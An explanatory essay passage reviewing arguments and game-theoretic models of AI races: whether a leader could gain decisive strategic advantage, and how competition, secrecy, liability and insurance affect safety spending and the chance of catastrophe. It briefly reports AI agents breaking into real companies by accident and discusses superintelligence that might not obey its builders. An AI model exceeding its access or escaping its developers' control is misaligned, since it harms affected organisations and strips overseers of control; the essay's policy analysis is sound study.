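A developer would also need a large and lasting lead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no single advance would be enough. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels, and suggest that a developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Getting far ahead and staying there could be difficult for several reasons.

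The first developer to reach a new level of capability has to find out what works, and followers can then copy it. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation, which requires only ordinary paid access to the leader's product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that researchers still move between the leading labs and between countries, taking their knowledge with them.

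A well-resourced government could steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest can stop the best-funded state attacks. People generally place AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five in a few months would be very hard, so a government that suddenly realised it had a valuable lead might not be able to protect it.

How much a theft helps depends on how fast the leader is improving. A model stolen three months ago has 84 per cent of the leader's current capability if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5 per cent if it doubles every month. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies and enough skill to improve them. The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best model to itself, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. Copying is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will get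 far ahead at the current pace, but a weaker one if progress becomes much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might also help companies defend themselves, and that better algorithms could let a leader pull away even if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns.

### Factories, armies and nuclear weapons

Even a developer with a very large lead in software would need time to turn it into power. An AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but somebody still has to get the materials, build a factory and train people to use the drones. Rendall and colleagues cite the sceptical argument that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the view of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that countries can quickly turn AI into military dominance.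 Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

Chips and electricity cause similar delays. AI that is good at designing chips can't immediately produce them, because building a chip factory takes years. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could eventually improve hardware and produce more of it, as well as write better software, which would create a much more powerful feedback loop. But a loop that depends on factories and power stations is slower than one that involves only software, and easier for other countries to see.

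Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in November that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. If they are right, the country that builds the best AI may not be the one that benefits most from it. A country six months behind in AI development could be two years ahead in using AI in its hospitals, factories and armed forces. This argument is weakest for cyberattacks, because software can attack other software without a new factory or chain of command. AI agents have already broken into real companies by accident.

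Nuclear weapons are a more direct obstacle to world domination. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and the leader in AI finds a way to disable 99 per cent of them. Six remain, enough to destroy several large cities, and few governments would accept that risk. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might help to overcome nuclear deterrence, such as by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these methods. Submarine crews can change their routes and armies can build decoys before anyone knows exactly what the AI will be able to do. Even if there were an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described, the resulting AI might still be unable to find a quiet submarine in a noisy ocean.

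The leader's rivals could also act first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments that fear domination to consider sabotage or even missile strikes, which could stop work at a particular data centre almost instantly. This could prevent a decisive advantage, but it might start a war, and it would only work for a while. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, and as algorithms and chips improve, developers need fewer large, conspicuous buildings to reach a given level of capability.

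Finally, the argument depends on somebody controlling the winning system, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an intelligence explosion would make losing control more likely.

### Could a slow transition still be decisive?

Several of these doubts assume the transition would take years, giving rivals time to respond. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, that a gradual transition doesn't rule out domination. As technology advances faster, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger technological gap, so a once unimportant lead can become decisive.

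Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. That is enough to win many kinds of war. An air force from 1945, with jets, radar and atomic bombs, would easily have beaten one from 1935. But it isn't obviously enough to dominate a country with a nuclear deterrent, since a nuclear power with the technology of 1985 could still have devastated one with the technology of 1995.

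In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers whether a country could come to dominate more slowly and peacefully, through economic growth alone. In an ordinary economy, two countries with the same steady growth rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do nearly all the work, a larger economy can build more of them, and its growth may speed up. The country that starts ahead could then keep widening its lead.

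If AI progress accelerates, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose the leader's capability doubles in 12 months, then again in six, then in three, and so on, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader is 1.19 times as capable as the rival after its first doubling, 1.41 times after the second, twice after the third, 2.8 times after the fourth and almost 4.8 times after the fifth. In reality the doublings would have to stop getting faster at some point, and the size of the final gap would depend on when.

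Kokotajlo and Davidson show that gradual progress alone does not rule out domination by the leader. But their argument depends on the leader keeping most of its gains at home. In the past, fast-growing countries have exported their products, invested abroad and taught their methods to others, often because doing so made them richer. A leader that wanted to outgrow everyone would have to limit this for years, while its rivals could see its new power stations and factories from space. They might copy it, form an alliance, or attack it while they still could. A long transition therefore makes the fourth step of the argument harder to defend, even if it does not weaken the second.

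### Companies and countries

A company can win customers much faster than its rivals without being about to dominate the world. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic's by about ten times. If two companies started level and grew at 3.5 and ten times a year, the faster one would have about eight times the other's revenue after two years, the same ratio as in the table's most extreme three-month case. But it would still have to obey the law, pay taxes and apply for permission to connect its data centres to the grid, and its government could regulate it, break it up or take it over.

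Revenue contributes to a technical lead because it pays for more computing power, which helps a company build better models and earn more revenue. Todd calls this a flywheel. But competition from open-source models pushes prices down, so the company that creates the most value may not be able to keep most of it.

A state that wanted to use a leading AI company's advantage against other states would need control of the company's models and a way to turn them into power abroad. Rival states would have much stronger reasons to resist than a competitor losing market share, and they could use espionage and military force as well as legal action. Being first is therefore much more likely to bring commercial leadership than power over other states, and companies are already competing for that leadership.

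## Why would a race make developers invest less in safety?

A race makes developers invest less in safety if finishing first is worth a lot and safety work slows them down. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, and most reach this result. The models differ on how much one careful developer can achieve, whether rivals should see each other's progress, and whether greater danger makes anyone slow down. Their numbers come from assumptions, not data from real companies, so they are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

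### A lead buys safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

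A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It compares two options:

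- Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*, the chance that its own AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*.

The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, where *d* is the lead over the second-best team.

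With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The follower would now have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it an expected value of 0.3, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5).

The follower never wins in this version of the race, but its presence still makes the winner less safe. At full enmity, a lead of 0.05 would allow a safety level of only 0.05. If real developers behave like these teams, the small gaps between today's leading companies reduce safety.

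### Should rivals know where they stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more, compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
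|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to invest less in safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

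Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI companies should keep their progress secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that states may learn that they are far apart, which lets the leader take more care, or that they are close, which makes both take less. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.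 In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they know to reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one.

### When haste pays

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many rounds and asked when regulators should intervene. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those who do well.

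In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Ignoring the smaller costs and benefits, and counting a whole prize won at normal speed as 1, a developer can expect:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

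Each developer gets a higher payoff by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each gets 0.3, less than the 0.5 each would get if both were safe.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33 per cent at this speed. But safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 per cent. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, three times the half prize a safe developer wins from the same two races. Between 33 and 78 per cent, Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful out of self-interest, so regulation changes nothing. Below 33 per cent, everyone in the race gains from rushing, so a safety rule makes them worse off.

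In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do well without help. If the risk of a setback is small, regulators might want to encourage risk-taking. A short race with more than two teams needs regulation over a wider range of risks, because it is more likely that a competitor is unsafe and wins.

The weakness is that Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. On that measure, a 30 per cent chance of a setback is worth accepting to move 50 per cent faster. That may be reasonable if the setback is a failed product, but not if it kills people who had no stake in the race. Han and colleagues report that their short-race results also hold when the competitors share the damage, but this still leaves out harm to everyone else. Their warning about harmful regulation is therefore much more persuasive for ordinary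 business risks than for catastrophes.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The most detailed recent model is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each lab always uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for serving customers.

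The danger in any month rises with the AI's capability and rate of progress, and falls as researchers learn more about safety. Gan assumes that a year of safety research reduces all later danger by about 64 per cent. Delay therefore helps by giving safety researchers more time.

A lab's payoff is

*survival* × *discount* × (*B* + *p*Π)

where *survival* is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, *discount* reduces the payoff if the lab finishes later, *B* is the value of the lab's business, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of one lab's business, which makes it half the value of the whole industry.

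Now suppose one of the three labs considers finishing a month later. Discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent. The lab also loses ground to its rivals, which lowers its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points and its expected payoff by another 2.5 per cent. In total, the delay reduces its expected payoff by 2.75 per cent.

In return the lab gets a lower risk of catastrophe. But its own research produces only a third of the danger, so when it delays alone, the risk falls by only a third as much as it would if all three labs delayed. To make the month worthwhile, a delay by all three would have to reduce the total hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. Gan calls this figure the lab's "hurdle". (He adds up the monthly rates of danger, so a reduction of 8.3 per cent here is not quite the same as 8.3 percentage points of probability.)

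For any number of labs, the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 7.5 per cent and a prize share of one half, the hurdle has these parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25.
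- Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only its own share of the hazard.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5.

A common rule that delayed every lab by the same month would leave their chances of winning unchanged and would reduce all of the danger at once. Only the 0.25 for discounting would remain. The slower pace that follows makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Situation | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
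|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts its own hazard in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1 per cent share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

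The share of the problem attributed to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after labs start counting their own hazard in full. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the possible improvement. If each lab first starts counting its own hazard in full, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that provides only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' undercounting of hazard multiply each other's effects. Under the contest, a lab loses only 2.5 per cent from a month of delay, but this becomes 7.5 per cent because the lab gets a third of the benefit.

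### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from evidence. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they did. Discounting and shared hazard couldn't fully explain such fast racing, so the contest had to explain the rest. The contest's large share of the hurdle is therefore partly a result of his method.

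If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share of the improvement would fall from 65 to 44 per cent. If the chance were below about 12 per cent, Gan's method would stop working, because discounting and shared hazard alone would make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 to 10 per cent, although they weren't asked specifically about a full-speed race.

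The benefits of a common rule also depend on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, delay would only leave people exposed to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Gan also doesn't count any danger after the period ends. The best common rule in his model, 0.06 per cent, is close to a complete halt, since racing labs spend roughly 800 times as much. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent. Those figures are probably a better guide to what a politically feasible agreement could achieve.

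In Gan's model, labs don't cut their safety budgets, because he fixes them in advance. The race harms safety by leaving less time for safety research. When he makes every lab spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also controlled their speed. A voluntary agreement on safety audits, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not remove the incentive to go faster.

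### More competitors

In Gan's model, labs devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most they can, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

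Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their model fits the race claim more closely because its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

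An invented example shows how staying in a dangerous race could be rational. Four firms are racing, and the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If one firm quits, the chance falls to 29 per cent. Each firm loses 400 in a catastrophe, whether or not it is still racing, and gains 100 if it wins safely. A firm that stays has a 17.5 per cent chance of winning safely, so it expects to lose 102.5. A firm that quits expects to lose 116. So each firm stays, though all four would be better off if nobody raced.

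This helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, firms in this position may sincerely want regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure on them. The same economists found that giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but can make it safer when there are few firms. In that case, restricting computing power could make AGI less safe. They also think a cautious public project could encourage private firms to be more careful.

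### Publishing everything

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication would slow the labs to the pace a common rule would set. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all of them. A lab would then get a third of the benefit of its own speed and face a third of the danger, so it would weigh the two as the whole industry would.

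Gan has a good argument that openness weakens the motive to race, but it requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and a lab that kept some work private would again gain from rushing. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could read the publications too. He also assumes that shared research advances at the speed of the labs' average effort, but three labs that pooled their discoveries might progress faster than any one of them alone. It therefore doesn't follow that publishing more of today's research would slow AI down.

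### One careful lab

If one lab in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That would still be a very large benefit from one company's decision, but the company would give up most of its chance of winning.

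Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such a decision. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The two models agree more than they seem to, since rivals also slow down in Gan's model, though only part of the way. Gan doubts that a voluntary pledge would last, because the lab that made it could always gain by speeding up again, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a commitment that other firms have reason to believe.

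When one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals may slow down or speed up. In Gan's model with three labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times one lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times, the point where the response changes direction, and nobody has measured the actual ratio.

### Can rivals hold back together?

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it, but real companies can watch each other and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

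Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If one firm slows to the safe pace while the other keeps racing, it gives up growth of 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two numbers divide the possible outcomes:

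| Rate of disaster from racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, because the extra profit is worth the danger to both |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but permanent racing can't, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but may still race because neither trusts the other to hold back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 90 per cent of the maximum speed of development, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

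Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's new models only six months after it builds them, the firm can race for six months before anyone responds. With safety research at half speed, that gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, which it may keep after its rivals start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases danger, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. AI companies can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to whether companies should reveal their progress.

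Even so, more information doesn't always help. Another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. If both firms see immediately when the other stops, competition takes them further than a monopolist might go, but they do stop. If they find out slowly enough, they may keep racing until disaster strikes.

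Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might both stop at once, but speeding up detection can then worsen the outcome before further increases in speed improve it. Each firm becomes more willing to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops first.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a less mathematical account of when AI companies could cooperate. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other, gain a lot when all are cautious, and lose a lot when all are reckless. It is also more likely if a company loses little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by being reckless when others are careful. These last two conditions are the hardest to meet in a race with one large prize.

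### Does greater danger slow anyone down?

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms stop racing if the danger is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player waits or deploys its AI. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

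The disagreement comes from what a developer thinks its own restraint would achieve. If a catastrophe would hit everyone equally and would be just as likely whether or not this developer waits, its choice depends only on the prize. In the example of the four firms, quitting lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which reduces a firm's expected loss by only 4 and isn't enough to make it quit. If quitting lowered the chance by ten points, the expected loss would fall by 40 and the firm would leave the race.

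Warnings about catastrophe may not slow a developer that believes its rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway. They are more likely to influence a clear leader, which can substantially reduce the danger by slowing down, or a group of developers that can all stop together.

### Competition can also improve safety

Pressure from customers and courts might keep an AI obedient, and it can also give companies a reason to invest in safety more generally. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that AI companies face this pressure. They add that employees may care about the effects of their work, a motive that models of pure profit-seeking leave out.

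Armstrong and colleagues assume that every unit of safety lowers a team's score by 1, which rules out safety helping a team win. Suppose instead that customers value safety, so that each unit also adds *k* to the score. A follower that is behind by *d* then has to cut its safety by *d*/(1 − *k*) to overtake the leader, and the leader's safety rises to *d*/(*e*(1 − *k*)), where *e* is enmity. If *d* is 0.3, *e* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 instead of 0.3. If *k* is above 1, safer teams are more likely to win, and competition makes everyone safer. The conclusion that races are dangerous therefore depends on *k* being small.

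*k* may well be large for failures that customers notice. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't inspect a complex AI system any more than airline passengers can inspect the software that flies the plane. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and the driver may not take the pedestrians into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed or spread over many people.

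Being first may also be less valuable than the models assume. Followers can copy the leader, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of being first. If so, developers lose little by taking their time. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead. Companies that are close together would still feel pressure, but one with a large lead would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

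### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can make a company care about harm to strangers, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger, even though society would gain from spending up to a hundred times as much.

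Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could help to close this gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky behaviour, demand precautions and fund safety research. But insurance also makes the developer less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. The overall effect is good only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this loss of care.

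Trout thinks insurance could improve safety most where a catastrophe would harm outsiders, because customers already push companies to avoid accidents that affect the customers themselves. He doesn't expect the market to provide the right kind of insurance on its own. Insurers compete too, and some have underpriced risks to gain market share or encouraged clients to complete checklists instead of reducing danger. He therefore recommends legally requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, and banning them from covering themselves through an insurer owned by a single company. Trout discloses that he works for an AI insurance company, but he is arguing for less competition between insurers.

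No payment can compensate anyone after human extinction, so liability for the worst disasters has to change developers' behaviour beforehand. *Strategic Preemption* finds that well-designed private liability can do this even for existential risks, because a loss that falls on one developer in particular still affects its decision, while a shared catastrophe cancels out. The difficult part is making a developer pay for danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

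### Which assumptions decide the result?

The value of arriving first matters most in Gan's model. If a month's head start improved a lab's odds half as much as he assumes, the labs would spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent instead of 75 per cent. If it improved them twice as much, the labs would go as fast as they could. The prize for arriving first could be as extreme as a decisive strategic advantage, but the models don't require that. Commercial leadership is enough to make companies hurry, as long as customers don't easily switch to whoever comes second.

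The models also apply only if safety work takes time or resources that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. This is plausible for months of testing before a release, but less so for work that also makes a product more reliable. Competition could easily produce AI systems that are polite, dependable and good at following everyday instructions while their developers neglect rare dangers that no customer has seen. Evidence that products are getting safer would then be a poor guide to those dangers.

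In these models, skipping safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer who expects AI to obey without much safety work would reject that assumption, and would see little reason to slow down even if every rival offered to slow down too.

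## Does expecting an obedient AI make racing more likely?

Expecting an obedient AI makes racing more attractive, because building superintelligence first benefits a country only if it can control what it builds. But people who doubt that AI will obey may still race, because they expect a rival to build it anyway or because they trust only themselves to control it.

### A game with an unreliable servant

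Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The invented payoffs below illustrate how the decision depends on obedience. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one builds a superintelligence and it obeys, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −5. If it doesn't obey, both get −20. If both race, each wins half the time.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI obeys if only one country races, and *q* the chance if both do. *q* is probably lower, because a contest leaves less time for safety work. The expected payoffs are:

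- Racing alone is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20.
- Holding back while the rival races is worth −5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 20.
- Racing against a racing rival is worth 2.5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 22.5*q* − 20, since 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5.

If the rival holds back, racing beats the safe payoff of 3 only when *p* is above about 0.77. If the rival races, racing too beats holding back only when *q* is more than two thirds of *p*.

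| *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | What each country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | −6.5 | −2 | Races, whatever the other does |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 | −6.5 | −8.75 | Races only if it expects the other to hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −2 | −11 | −8.75 | Races only if it expects the other to race |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −2 | −11 | −13.25 | Holds back, whatever the other does |

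The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The third row is a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other.

Even if the AI is certain to obey, each side gets only 2.5 if both race, less than the 3 each gets if both hold back. Someone who fully accepts the Jeeves view should therefore still want a common rule in this game, although they would break it if nobody enforced it.

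One confident country is enough to start a race. Suppose the third row is accurate, but one government believes that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.9. That government will race whatever its rival does. The rival judges the danger realistically and would hold back against a cautious opponent. Against this one, it expects −8.75 if it races and −11 if it doesn't, so it races too, and both countries lose.

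Better safety research can have the same effect. If researchers raised *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, two countries that had trusted each other to hold back would be tempted to race, and their payoffs would fall from 3 to −2. If they were going to race anyway, the same research would improve their payoffs from −8.75 to −2. This is a reason to agree on limits before anyone is confident of control, rather than to do less safety research.

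Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analysed a more detailed game in which one state may be ahead. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and varied how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. In the case where the states are level, the winner takes everything and extra speed matters a lot, their formulas imply that a mutual pause can last once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause even while its rival races only if a catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad.

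A clear lead makes the two states behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both took equal care, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does. The state behind races even if the leader pauses, because taking less care gives it the best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

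Rendall and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. However, a state that "pauses" in their model can still win, so pausing there means developing AI with maximum care. An agreement that nobody builds superintelligence at all would remove the prize as well as the danger. Their evidence that fear of losing control is growing is mostly public letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what governments will do under pressure. They also quote President Trump, who proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

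### The case for racing to stay ahead

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued for racing without assuming that superintelligence would obey. He called controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could be catastrophic. He also expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and thought the free world's survival depended on getting it before China.

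Aschenbrenner thought a lead would make the United States safer. If it were well ahead, it could use part of its lead to work on alignment when AI development became dangerous, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, and a lead of only a month or two would leave far less. The best American models are currently some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which puts the lead between those two cases.

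Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off supporting it than competing.

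The argument for racing is strong if a careless rival is certain to race, because holding back doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a careful country would have an 80 per cent chance of controlling its AI, and its rival only 40 per cent. If the careful country holds back, its expected payoff is 15 × 0.4 − 20, or −14. If it races and stays ahead, its expected payoff is 30 × 0.8 − 20, or 4. Even a close race in which the chance of obedience fell to 50 per cent would be worth −8.75, still better than −14.

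Amodei's offer to share the benefits should also weaken the rival's motive to race, because losing would be less frightening. If the loser got 2 instead of −5, a country would join a race only when *q* was above about 85 per cent of *p*, instead of 67 per cent. But the rival would have to trust the coalition to share even after it had gained military superiority, when nobody could force it to.

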